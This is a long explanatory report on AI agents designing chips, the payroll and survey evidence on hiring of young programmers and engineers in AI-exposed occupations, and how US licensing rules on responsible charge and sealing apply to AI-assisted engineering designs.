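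OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that, at its peak, the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems on three models that anyone can download. Shan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis, who watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, think Nvidia's newer Rubin chip is a fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. They find that Jalapeño produces more output per megawatt than Rubin and about the same output per dollar. AI made Jalapeño's main units only about a tenth smaller, so most of its advantage over the older Nvidia systems probably comes from its architecture and newer memory.

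Jalapeño runs finished models and isn't designed to train new ones, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). The chip can run the agents that help design a successor, but that successor will be trained on other companies' chips.

### Agents that work from a specification

In other 2026 projects, agents did nearly all the work after people had written down what they wanted. Krishna and colleagues at the start-up Verkor built an agent system, Design Conductor, that produced a simple processor called VerCore. Two months later, an improved system produced VerTQ, a circuit that compresses a language model's working memory (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, *Design Conductor 2.0*, 2026). In August, another start-up, Architect Labs, announced Redwood, a chip design for robots and drones. *AI with Authority, from Application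 to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directed a group of agents on evenings and weekends and sent a small design to a factory. Several of these designs use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a user can rearrange after manufacture.

| Project | What people supplied | What agents did | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore | A 219-word specification and a reference simulator | Circuit code, tests and layout in 12 hours | A layout file, with a calculated clock speed of 1.48 GHz |
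| VerTQ | About a page of requirements, the published algorithm and existing software | Architecture, circuit code, tests and layout in 80 hours | A layout for an FPGA at 125 MHz, tested in simulation |
| Redwood | A specification by two architects | Circuit code, verification and firmware in under two weeks | Running on an FPGA at 250 MHz |
| One-person project | Direction and choice of design | Most of the design work and proofs in five weeks | Tape-out on a factory run shared with other small designs |

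VerCore would be about as fast as an Intel Celeron processor from 2011. Its layout uses a 7-nanometre process that academics devised for research, so no factory could make it as it stands. The design also missed its target of 1.6 GHz. The agent sometimes treated Verilog like ordinary software, whose lines run one after another, and once concluded that fewer lines of code would make a faster circuit. It corrected such mistakes when the layout tools reported the actual speed.

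The result depended heavily on the specification, which limited the average number of clock ticks per instruction. Without that limit, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. An experienced designer would hardly need to be told to keep this number low, but the agent apparently did not infer it. In March, Krishna and colleagues concluded that experienced architects would remain crucial. By May they found the new system much better at architecture, which suggests that this weakness may not last, although they sell the system and chose which designs to present.

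VerTQ shows why verification is harder than design for agents too. The agent found and fixed an error in one of the calculating units it had designed, but Krishna and colleagues had too few servers to test the whole design on more than 64 tokens of context, while models in use often handle tens of thousands. The agent's instructions also excluded all error handling, which a commercial chip would normally need.

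Architect Labs claims that Redwood has 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, but that figure is partly an estimate. According to R&D World, the company measured its design on the FPGA and then modelled how it would perform if Samsung made it with an 8-nanometre process. Redwood would also have to beat a faster successor to the Jetson, which Nvidia has announced for 2027.

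### What chip-design start-ups aim at

The best-known company in the field is Ricursive Intelligence, which Goldie and Mirhoseini founded after their work on AlphaChip. They want to create a loop in which AI designs better chips, which then train better AI. According to Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, they aim to cut chip design from years to weeks. They also speak of moving from "fabless" companies, which outsource manufacturing, to "designless" ones, which would outsource design too.

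Investors valued Ricursive Intelligence at $4 billion in January 2026, according to its law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026). The company had fewer than ten employees at the time, and investors were betting on its founders. The founders' main public result is AlphaChip, which automated layout at a company that already had the circuits, the engineers and years of past designs. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* presents the case for the company, but Sequoia is one of its investors.

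Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a survey of the industry, argues that the scarcest input is data, because most real chip designs stay inside the companies that made them. Firms that sell finished chips have more trouble getting this data, since chip companies see them as competitors. If that is right, Nvidia and Google have an advantage over the start-ups. Nvidia already trains AI on its own circuit code.

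Companies that sell tools to chip engineers have more customers, but not much more evidence. The chief executive of ChipAgents told Reuters (*Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60 million to accelerate chip design*) that its software saves the most time in verification, where companies also spend the most. Cadence, one of the largest chip-software firms, said its agent had reached "Level 5", the top of Cadence's own scale of autonomy, then told a reporter that this applied to one domain. The speed-ups that such firms advertise are their own or their customers' figures, as Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) notes, and they use different baselines.

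### Factories, errors and power

Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI plans to make most of the first Jalapeño chips around the end of 2027, about 25 months after tape-out. If every chip took that long after its design was finished, agents would still have to wait about two years for a chip even if they could design it in two weeks.

| Time to design | Time from first design work to large-scale production |
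|---|---|
| 24 months | 49 months |
| 9 months | 34 months |
| 2 weeks | about 25 months |

Cutting design from nine months to two weeks makes that stage about 20 times as fast but shortens the whole process by only a quarter. Some of the 25 months is business planning and competition for factory space, which a richer or more determined company could shorten. Much of it is physical work. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI had been testing actual chips for only three months by late August 2026, which leaves about six months for manufacture and packaging. OpenAI's slides show a model running on the chip early in the year, so manufacture and packaging may have taken less time.

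According to *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), the strongest objection to AI architects is that they must predict today what the workloads of 2028 will be. The paper answers that faster design lets them predict less far ahead, but this removes only the design time from the forecast. Large-scale production comes two years after tape-out, so even an instant design would depend on a forecast, and AI models have changed a great deal in less than two years.

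Errors cost far more in chips than in software. Krishna and colleagues put the price of one set of masks, the stencils used to print a chip, at over $30 million for the newest 2-nanometre process. If a design has a 10 per cent chance of an error that requires new masks, the average cost is $3 million, not counting months of delay. A check that halves the risk is worth up to $1.5 million, so a company can afford to pay many engineers to check an agent's work. Some problems cost less to tolerate. OpenAI found improvements after testing its first Jalapeño chips, and sent the factory a second version that should do about 25 per cent more work per watt.

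An agent could avoid the factory by using FPGAs, which it can reconfigure in hours, but they are much slower than ordinary chips. The same Verkor system designed an encryption circuit that reached 1 GHz on an FPGA and a calculated 3.2 GHz in a layout for an ordinary chip.

The remaining costs are also hard for AI to remove. Sequoia Capital estimates that a 3-nanometre chip costs $600 million to $650 million to develop, with labour accounting for 50 to 70 per cent. If AI did all of that labour for free, development would still cost roughly $180 million to $325 million. The company also needs a factory such as TSMC's, which makes Jalapeño, and memory from another supplier.

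According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip for output per watt because the company's main limit is the power available to its data centres, not money or floor space. A data centre that replaced its old chips with ones that do 1.5 times as much work per watt could run about 50% more agents on the same power supply. But each such gain requires a new generation of chips and another wait for the factory to make them, and computing for experiments was already one of the limits on the software loop.

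### Who approves a chip before manufacture

Engineers usually approve the architecture, the verification results and the final layout before a company pays for masks. Despite their name, sign-off checks are carried out by programs, and a person then decides whether to accept the results. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys's new agents cover the work from verification to sign-off but leave the approval checkpoints to people. Google's TPU designers had the same approval role for AlphaEvolve's circuit.

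These approvals are company practice, since a chip design doesn't need a licensed engineer's seal. Synopsys insists that people "will and must always be in the loop", but a chip company could drop a checkpoint whenever it trusted the automatic checks enough to make the masks without it. Krishna and colleagues expect the remaining approvals to be about what to build. They predict that a team of 100 or more, which now works on a single chip, will split into small groups that each take their own design from idea to layout, with agents doing almost all of the other engineering. Whether this leaves work for as many engineers depends on how many more chips companies want and how many of them factories have room to make.

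## Employment and pay records for programmers and engineers

Most engineers don't work at AI companies or on chip projects, and the evidence about their jobs comes from payrolls, job advertisements and government surveys. By late 2026 employers were hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do, but they were not dismissing existing employees at an unusually high rate.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed US evidence. It uses records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for other firms, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with.

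Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as it did in the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). About half of that gap is a fall in employment, and the rest is missed growth.

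Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample grew by 6 per cent. The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations, since those already employed there left or lost their jobs less often than before. Employment fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, and was flat or rising where people mostly work through tasks with it.

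Large firms and exposed occupations make up a larger share of the ADP sample than of the US economy. By 2024 the sample showed a gap of 13 percentage points between the most and least exposed young workers, while a large government survey showed a gap of only 2. But in professional, information and financial services, where many software developers work, the gaps were similar, at 23 points in the ADP sample and 21 in the survey.

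### Software developers

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, publishes separate ADP figures for software developers. Between November 2022 and October 2026, employment fell a lot for developers aged 22 to 25, fell modestly for the next-youngest groups, and grew for older developers.

Two second-hand accounts report that employment in the youngest group fell by about 20 per cent, but they start from different dates. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Stanford AI Index 2026* measures from 2024, and Building in Public's *Pulling Up the Ladder* (2026) measures from a peak in late 2022. Both can be right only if employment hardly changed between late 2022 and 2024, or if the two figures end at different times. The start date matters because AI was much worse at programming in 2022 than in 2024, so an early fall would point to other causes.

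Older developers have done better. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, though more slowly. Over the year to July 2026, online advertisements for developers also grew faster than those for other occupations. Companies may want more experienced people. According to Black Enterprise's *Job Market Trends Show Laid-Off Workers Often Take Pay Cuts* (2026), employers advertising mid-career jobs in all fields asked for about 10 per cent more experience than three years earlier.

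Pay has changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Pay for the youngest software developers rose somewhat faster than for older ones, although the difference later shrank. This could happen without anyone getting a raise. If a firm has one young developer on $80,000 and another on $120,000, and it stops filling the lower-paid post, average pay rises from $100,000 to $120,000. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay at many technology companies.

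Graduates' earnings have fallen much more than pay within occupations. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. These results are consistent because a computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop earns less, but does not reduce the average pay of programmers.

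### Other counts and other countries

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that compared white-collar employment with its growth trend from 2005 to 2019. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than that trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average.

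The 1.5 million figure is less certain than the 700,000 because it is based on the assumption that growth would have continued at its pre-pandemic pace. The researchers attribute the gap to people companies never hired, and warn that AI may not explain all of it.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs in the United States that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. That is roughly 0.3 per cent of the 1.7 million people whom US employers typically lay off or discharge each month for all reasons. The count may be too high because it includes layoffs that companies would have made anyway, or too low because it misses jobs that companies decided not to fill because of AI.

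Evidence from France also suggests that AI affects hiring. In May, Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturers and service firms in the euro area that used AI more tended to expect faster employment growth. In October it reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. However, drawing on a survey of about 7,000 firms, Genre and Parpais report that French firms expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

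*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. In November 2026, Statistics Canada again found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

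The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in occupations highly exposed to AI now have more trouble finding work. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed occupations grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025. People in exposed occupations lost or left jobs at about the same rate as others. These findings are consistent with the employment figures, because an occupation can keep growing while it becomes harder to enter.

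A general hiring slump probably explains much of the trouble young Canadians have had finding work. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the problem was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20 per cent by mid-2026. Teenagers rarely work as programmers, and many of the jobs they do, such as serving food, have little exposure to AI.

The most direct evidence against AI as the cause comes from Denmark. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern by age there, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. But a study of US résumés and job advertisements found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't. Firms that adopt AI differ from others in many ways, so neither study settles the question.

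### Rival causes

**Interest rates.** The US Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. Software often costs money for years before it earns any, and higher rates make later earnings worth less. A million dollars due in five years is worth about $951,000 today at 1 per cent interest, and about $784,000 at 5 per cent. Higher rates therefore give a company less reason to hire developers for a new product.

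Critics of the Stanford study, including economists at Google, blamed interest rates, according to Fortune. SIEPR cites two papers which found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve began raising rates but before ChatGPT appeared. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the gap barely changed. But their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on software. A better argument against this explanation is that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026.

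**Hiring after the pandemic began.** Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell about 30. It was back at its earlier relative level by November 2022. Over-hiring can explain the fall to that level, but it does not by itself explain the further 17-point decline.

A change in US tax law gave companies a strong reason not to hire developers from 2022, because they could no longer deduct the whole cost of research and software development in the year they paid for it. Suppose a small software company earns $1 million and spends all of it on US developers. Under the old rule, it would have had no taxable profit. Under the new one, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000, or $189,000 at the 21 per cent rate.

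Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the same gap when they left out computer occupations. So the tax rule can't explain what happened to young customer service workers or accountants, though it could explain part of the fall among developers. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States, and the overall gap has widened since.

**Education and remote work.** This table shows how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth after each adjustment Brynjolfsson and colleagues made.

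| Adjustment | Gap, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Of the three adjustments, only the one for education shrinks the gap much. If the pandemic damaged students' learning, employers may have become less willing to hire graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, and the smaller gap would be the better estimate. But AI is especially good at knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. With all three adjustments, the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a gap of zero.

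A company can look modern by blaming AI for layoffs instead of admitting to weak sales or over-hiring, which would make it look badly run. SIEPR notes that some companies seem to be cutting staff to free up cash for AI investments or to reverse pandemic hiring, and that economists and industry leaders doubt many of the announcements. The French Treasury says that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. This makes counts of layoffs attributed to AI less reliable, but it doesn't weaken the payroll evidence, which doesn't depend on the reasons companies give.

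AI probably explains some of the drop in junior hiring since 2024 but little of the drop in 2022. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues used their broadest set of controls in an earlier version of the study, the decline in occupations exposed to AI became statistically significant only in 2024.

### Programmers and engineers in official statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and pay data and ten-year projections for each occupation. The figures here come from its projections for 2024 to 2034, published in 2025, so they predate the strongest coding agents.

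| Occupation | Jobs in 2024 | Median pay, May 2024 | Projected change by 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 121,000 | $99,000 | −6% |
| Software developers and testers | 1.9 million | $131,000 | +15% |
| Civil engineers | 369,000 | $100,000 | +5% |
| Mechanical engineers | 293,000 | $102,000 | +9% |
| Electrical and electronics engineers | 288,000 | $119,000 | +7% |

In these statistics, programmers mainly write code to someone else's design, while developers also decide what the software should do. The projections therefore imply less demand for the Build tasks on Epoch AI's list and more for the Design tasks. But the United States had about half a million programmers in 2000, so most of the decline in their number happened long before language models could write code. Some of the decline came from employers giving similar work a new job title.

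Licensed work does not stand out in the table. Civil engineering, the field here where licences matter most, is projected to grow more slowly than software development, which needs no licence. Programmers don't need one either, yet they are the only group expected to shrink, so licensing does not explain the difference between programmers and developers.

An occupation's exposure to AI doesn't closely match its licensing requirements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues place civil engineers and lawyers in the second most exposed fifth of occupations, and mechanical engineers and software developers in the most exposed fifth. Their exposure scores measure what a language model could help with and don't account for what a company may legally let it do.

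If civil engineers kept their jobs while developers lost theirs, licences would not be the only possible explanation. Civil engineers visit sites and deal with soil, weather and local authorities, which is harder for AI agents than coding. Demand for their work also depends on public spending and construction. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, so AI may be adding work for civil and electrical engineers. Software companies also hired far more heavily during the pandemic, so they had more hiring to reverse.

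In the United States, engineers usually need several years of experience to get a licence, so few 22- to 25-year-olds in any engineering field have one. Licensing could help this group only indirectly, if firms hire trainees because they will need licensed engineers later.

A fairer comparison would look at engineers who do similar work under different licensing rules. Many mechanical engineers at manufacturers need no licence, while some who design systems for buildings do. If demand for both groups' work changed equally but only the first group lost junior jobs, licensing would be a much more plausible cause of the difference.

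### Hiring at the AI companies

AI companies use agents more heavily than almost any other employer, and they have kept hiring. Staff at the leading companies more than doubles every year, according to the estimates used in the growth models. OpenAI was still hiring in 2026, and new hires accounted for part of the increase in its safety work.

Demand for AI research has evidently grown faster than each person's output. Most employers' sales grow far more slowly than an AI company's, so the same AI agents could lead an ordinary software company to employ fewer people.

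SIEPR cites a study in which firms that bought AI services increased employment by 10 per cent over the next two years, with the increase mainly at firms that spent the most per employee. Growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, so this doesn't show that AI created the jobs.

Growth in total staff also doesn't show how many of the new employees are beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI are smaller and have more technical and more senior staff than other start-ups. If the leading AI companies hire in the same way, they could grow quickly for years while hiring few beginners.

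### Who trains the next senior engineers

A junior engineer has traditionally paid for part of their own training by doing routine work. Suppose a junior costs a company $150,000 a year and does routine work worth $120,000. The company spends a net $30,000 on training. If an agent can do the same routine work for $20,000, that is all the junior's work is now worth, and the training costs the company $130,000. (These numbers are invented.)

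A company that pays to train an engineer may not get the money back, because the engineer can leave for a competitor. Each company therefore does better by hiring experienced people trained elsewhere, but this stops working once too few companies train anyone. The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo, whose work Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, study this problem in apprenticeships.

The shortage of senior engineers would take years to appear. Suppose an industry has 1,000 senior engineers, of whom 40 retire each year. If it takes eight years to become senior and half of all juniors manage it, the industry has to hire 80 juniors a year to replace them. If it hires only 40, the number of senior engineers stays the same for eight years, then falls by 20 a year, reaching 760 twenty years after the cut.

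The records fit the start of this process, since employers are hiring fewer young people and keeping experienced ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentoring. If experience protects engineers' jobs, beginners who can't get a first job can't gain that protection.

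AI could also make the problem smaller. An AI assistant at a large call centre helped novices resolve 30 per cent more issues per hour but did not speed up the best workers, according to SIEPR. If agents teach as well as they assist, juniors could become useful sooner and need fewer years of training. But juniors could work faster with an assistant without learning to judge its advice. SIEPR also describes an experiment in Kenya in which less skilled business owners earned less with an AI adviser than without one because they followed generic suggestions that did not suit their businesses.

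Agents may also take over much senior work before the shortage of senior engineers arrives. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks within months, while a person needs years to become a senior engineer. Companies that expect this to continue have little reason to train people for jobs that may not exist in a decade, but they would lack experienced engineers if progress stalled.

Firms in licensed fields have less freedom to stop hiring trainees. A firm that will need a licensed engineer to seal its drawings in ten years has to employ trainees now or later hire from firms that did. But if AI agents do the calculations that trainees used to do, trainees may complete the required years without practising the judgment those years are supposed to teach.

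## Licensing law: what a human engineer must do before sealing a design

US states won't license trainees without those years of practice. Each state has its own licensing law and a board that enforces it. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) has 69 member boards, runs the licensing exams and writes model rules that states can copy (NCEES, 2025).

A candidate usually needs an accredited engineering degree, a pass in an exam on fundamentals, about four years of experience and a pass in a second exam on professional practice. About 36 jurisdictions now let candidates take the second exam before they finish their experience, according to NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026). The experience itself is harder to shorten. Boards generally give no credit for future work, because nobody can know in advance whether it will be relevant or good enough.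 Time spent selling engineering products counts only if the work required applying engineering principles. A trainee who spent four years passing an AI agent's calculations to a supervisor might struggle to meet that requirement.

### What the seal certifies

An engineer's seal is a stamp, now often electronic, that identifies the engineer and their licence. The Alabama Administrative Code's *Seal On Documents* requires engineers to seal, sign and date all final drawings, reports and calculations that they present to a client or a public agency. A drawing marked preliminary and not for construction needs no seal. So an AI agent can produce as many draft designs as a firm wants, and the sealing requirement applies when someone wants to build one.

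An engineer must also seal a design personally. NCEES's model rules require a digital signature to be under the sole control of the person using it, so an engineer can't give an AI agent the means to sign. The signature must become invalid if anyone changes the document, so if an agent corrects a single dimension in a signed drawing, the engineer has to sign again.

Alabama lets an engineer seal a document that the engineer prepared or had responsible charge of. An engineer can also seal a document prepared by another licensed engineer or surveyor, after reviewing it thoroughly enough to take responsibility for it. An AI agent has no licence, so on a plain reading, an Alabama engineer can't seal an agent's finished design even after a careful review, and needs to have been in responsible charge while the agent was working.

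California has defined responsible charge since 1977. The California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge* requires the engineer to make the engineering decisions, or to review and approve them before anyone acts on them. These include which alternatives to compare, which design standards and materials to use, and how to test the result. If someone else supplies design criteria, the engineer must determine whether they apply.

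California also has a test of whether an engineer was really in charge. The engineer must be able to answer questions from other licensed engineers in the same branch, in enough detail to leave little doubt about the engineer's technical knowledge of the work. The engineer must show that they made or approved the decisions and knew enough to do so, but doesn't have to defend the decisions as if in court.

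Suppose an agent chose the nine-metre floor beam from the earlier example after comparing thousands of others. A colleague might ask why the design assumes office loads when the owner has ordered library shelves, or how the beam connects to its columns. An engineer who had set the loads and studied the agent's shortlist could answer, but one who had only seen a report that every check had passed could not, even if the beam was safe.

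California's wording lets other people, and presumably software, propose decisions for the engineer's approval. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), quotes the society's stricter definition, which requires active engagement "from conception to completion" and excludes anyone who reviews drawings without having been involved in the design. An AI agent could do considerably more of the work under California's definition than under NSPE's.

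Licensing boards may object to how an engineer worked even when the design is sound. In *Bird v. Missouri Board of Architects*, the engineer Bruce Bird took over plans from an architect whose work he had not supervised. Bird reviewed the plans, made changes and sealed every page. Nobody claimed that the final plans were substandard, but Missouri's board still sought to discipline him.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

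On 17 July 1981, two walkways above the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell during a crowded dance, killing 114 people and injuring more than 200, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers in Skywalk Collapse Appeal for Return of Licenses*.

The walkways hung from the roof on steel rods, one above the other. In the original design, each rod ran from the roof through the upper walkway and down to the lower one, with a nut under each walkway to hold it up. The fabricator wanted to use two shorter rods, one from the roof to the upper walkway and another from the upper walkway to the lower. If each walkway puts a load of 1 on each rod, the rod from the roof carries 2 in both designs. But the load on the connection at the upper walkway rises from 1 in the original design to 2 in the changed one, because the lower walkway now hangs from the upper one.

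STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* summarises the court's findings about the engineer Daniel Duncan. Duncan approved the change, recommended it to the architect and approved the fabricator's detailed drawings without confirming that the new connection was acceptable. He never reviewed those drawings, although the firm's policy required it.

Jack Gillum, the firm's president, had sealed the design as engineer of record, the person legally answerable for it. In January 1986 the Missouri board revoked both engineers' licences and the firm's certificate to practise. A state appeals court upheld all three revocations in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* in 1988. That year Gillum also gave up a registration in Wisconsin, on terms that barred him from reapplying without the consent of the Wisconsin Examining Board of Architects,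 Professional Engineers, Designers, and Land Surveyors (1988).

Gillum and Duncan both lost their licences, although Duncan had dealt with the change to the rods. STRUCTURE magazine explains that the court concentrated on Gillum's failings as a manager. Missouri law made the engineer of record responsible for the fabricator's drawings as well as the firm's own, and Gillum had accepted that responsibility by signing the contract and using the seal. If an AI agent had approved the change instead of Duncan, Gillum's position would probably have been the same.

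### Rules about AI

Regulators mostly treat AI as another kind of software. In 1993, the Florida Administrative Code's *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* made engineers responsible for the results of any software they use. Zana Raybon, executive director of Florida's engineering board, wrote in October 2025 that only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility for engineering work. But Raybon also thought Florida's rules were not built for AI, and wondered whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" what an algorithm produces.

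In 2025 NCEES adopted a national statement, Position Statement 6.10, under which engineers keep ultimate responsibility for decisions, may not use AI to work outside their competence, and must independently check AI results before using them. The statement binds nobody until a state adopts it, so NCEES also urged state boards to write their own rules. In January 2026 the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to the state's engineers with a covering letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). The board wrote that Idaho had not adopted the statement into law or rule, but that it had noticed more engineering plans made with AI across the country and thought it prudent to share the guidance while it waited for regulation to develop.

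NSPE's ethics board has considered the matter in more detail, using a hypothetical case. An environmental engineer's mentor, who used to check the engineer's work, has retired. The engineer uses AI to write a report on a contaminant and to design changes to groundwater infrastructure, then checks the report thoroughly against professional journals but gives the design only a cursory review. The client finds dimensions that don't line up and missing safety features that local regulations require.

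The ethics board decided that using AI to draft the design was not unethical in itself, but sealing the design without maintaining responsible charge over it was. AI work needs at least as much scrutiny as a person's. The board accepted the report's accuracy and the engineer's control over it, but objected that the engineer had uploaded the client's information to an open AI system without permission and left out technical citations. It found that engineers have no general duty to tell clients they used AI unless the contract requires it, but recommended considering disclosure when AI plays a large part.

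The case fits awkwardly with NSPE's definition of responsible charge, because the AI wrote the first draft of the report and the engineer did most of the checking afterwards. The report was probably still acceptable because the engineer had spent a year studying the site, supplied the information and refined the prompts. So directing an agent can count as involvement, at least when the engineer already knows the subject well. The opinion doesn't make clear how much direction is enough for a long design project in which an agent makes hundreds of choices between messages.

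The opinion is also only advice, and binding rules on AI are rarer. Under the Mississippi State Board of Architecture's *New Architect Rules Effective June 8, 2026* (2026), for example, architects may not delegate critical decision-making to AI or other automated systems.

New Jersey is considering a much broader policy, which would cover doctors and pharmacists as well as engineers. Assembly Bill A4731, introduced in March 2026, would give the state's Division of Consumer Affairs six months to write a model policy on generative AI, and each licensing board about nine months to adapt and adopt it. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the bill had passed neither chamber by October 2026 and was waiting in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The bill defines no violation and sets no penalty, so its effect on engineers would depend almost entirely on what their own board added.

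In the UK, most engineering work needs no licence, although engineers can earn protected titles such as Chartered Engineer. Professional bodies provide guidance there. Traviss (2026), in *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*, reports that the Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers issued a statement in November 2026 on AI's opportunities, risks and safeguards. The Engineering Council, which oversees the UK titles, has a recent mutual recognition agreement with NCEES, but a British engineer who wants to seal drawings in a US state must still follow that state's rules, including any on AI.

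### A design that nobody could reproduce

North Carolina has specified in the most detail what an engineer must be able to do. The state board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require an engineer who uses AI to be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program", to understand the results fully, to verify the input data, and to keep records of inputs, methods and checks. Although these are guidelines, they interpret a binding rule that forbids engineers to seal work they were not in responsible charge of, so an engineer who ignored them would have trouble showing responsible charge.

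Eben, in *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed*, explains that until May 2024 a North Carolina engineer could have responsible charge only over an employee's work. The state has since relaxed its rule on who can do the work, and what matters now is the engineer's control and knowledge.

The meaning of "reproducing the output" is less clear. Suppose an agent compares 20,000 arrangements of beams and columns for a data centre and picks the one that uses the least steel. Repeating the whole search by hand, at ten minutes an arrangement, would take an engineer about 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of work, while recalculating only the chosen arrangement might take 40 hours. The guidelines don't forbid ordinary software, so the engineer could also write a conventional program to repeat the search.

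I think the lenient reading makes more sense. A language model can give a different answer each time, so even the agent might not reproduce its own output exactly. The seal is meant to ensure safety, so an engineer needs to confirm that a frame is strong enough, but not that no lighter frame exists. On this reading, engineers may seal AI designs that no person would have found, as long as a person can check them by established methods.

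Other designs would fail on either reading. An agent might propose a column with an unfamiliar shape, made from a new concrete mix, with another AI model's prediction as the only evidence of its strength. The engineer could not reproduce or explain the prediction. Crushing sample columns in a laboratory might show that the design is strong, perhaps more convincingly than a calculation would. But the guidelines also require the engineer to understand the result fully, so a cautious engineer would refuse to seal the design. The owner could then ask the agent for a more conventional design, or wait for researchers to find a way to calculate the column's strength.

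In effect, North Carolina limits sealed designs to those that some licensed person can follow. This limit rules out few of AI's best designs as long as they are clever combinations of familiar parts. It would rule out more if they moved further away from what engineers know. Chip companies have more freedom because they can accept a circuit that looks strange to their engineers once it passes verification.

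Rules like these reserve certain tasks for engineers, but they don't necessarily protect engineers' jobs. As an invented example, suppose an engineer works 1,800 hours a year on projects that need 300 hours each, and the law reserves 60 of those 300 hours of decisions, checks and records for the engineer. Without AI, the engineer completes six projects a year. If AI agents do everything else, the engineer can complete 30. Unless clients want five times as many sealed designs, the country would need fewer licensed engineers, and each would be responsible for many more buildings. It's also unclear whether one person could review 30 projects a year properly.

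### Who pays when an AI-assisted design fails

Responsible charge doesn't determine who pays for a failure, and California's definition expressly excludes financial liability. A client suing an engineering firm for negligence usually has to show that the firm fell below the standard of care, meaning the skill and diligence a reasonably careful professional would have used. According to The Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), a guide for architects, that standard is the same whatever tool the professional used.

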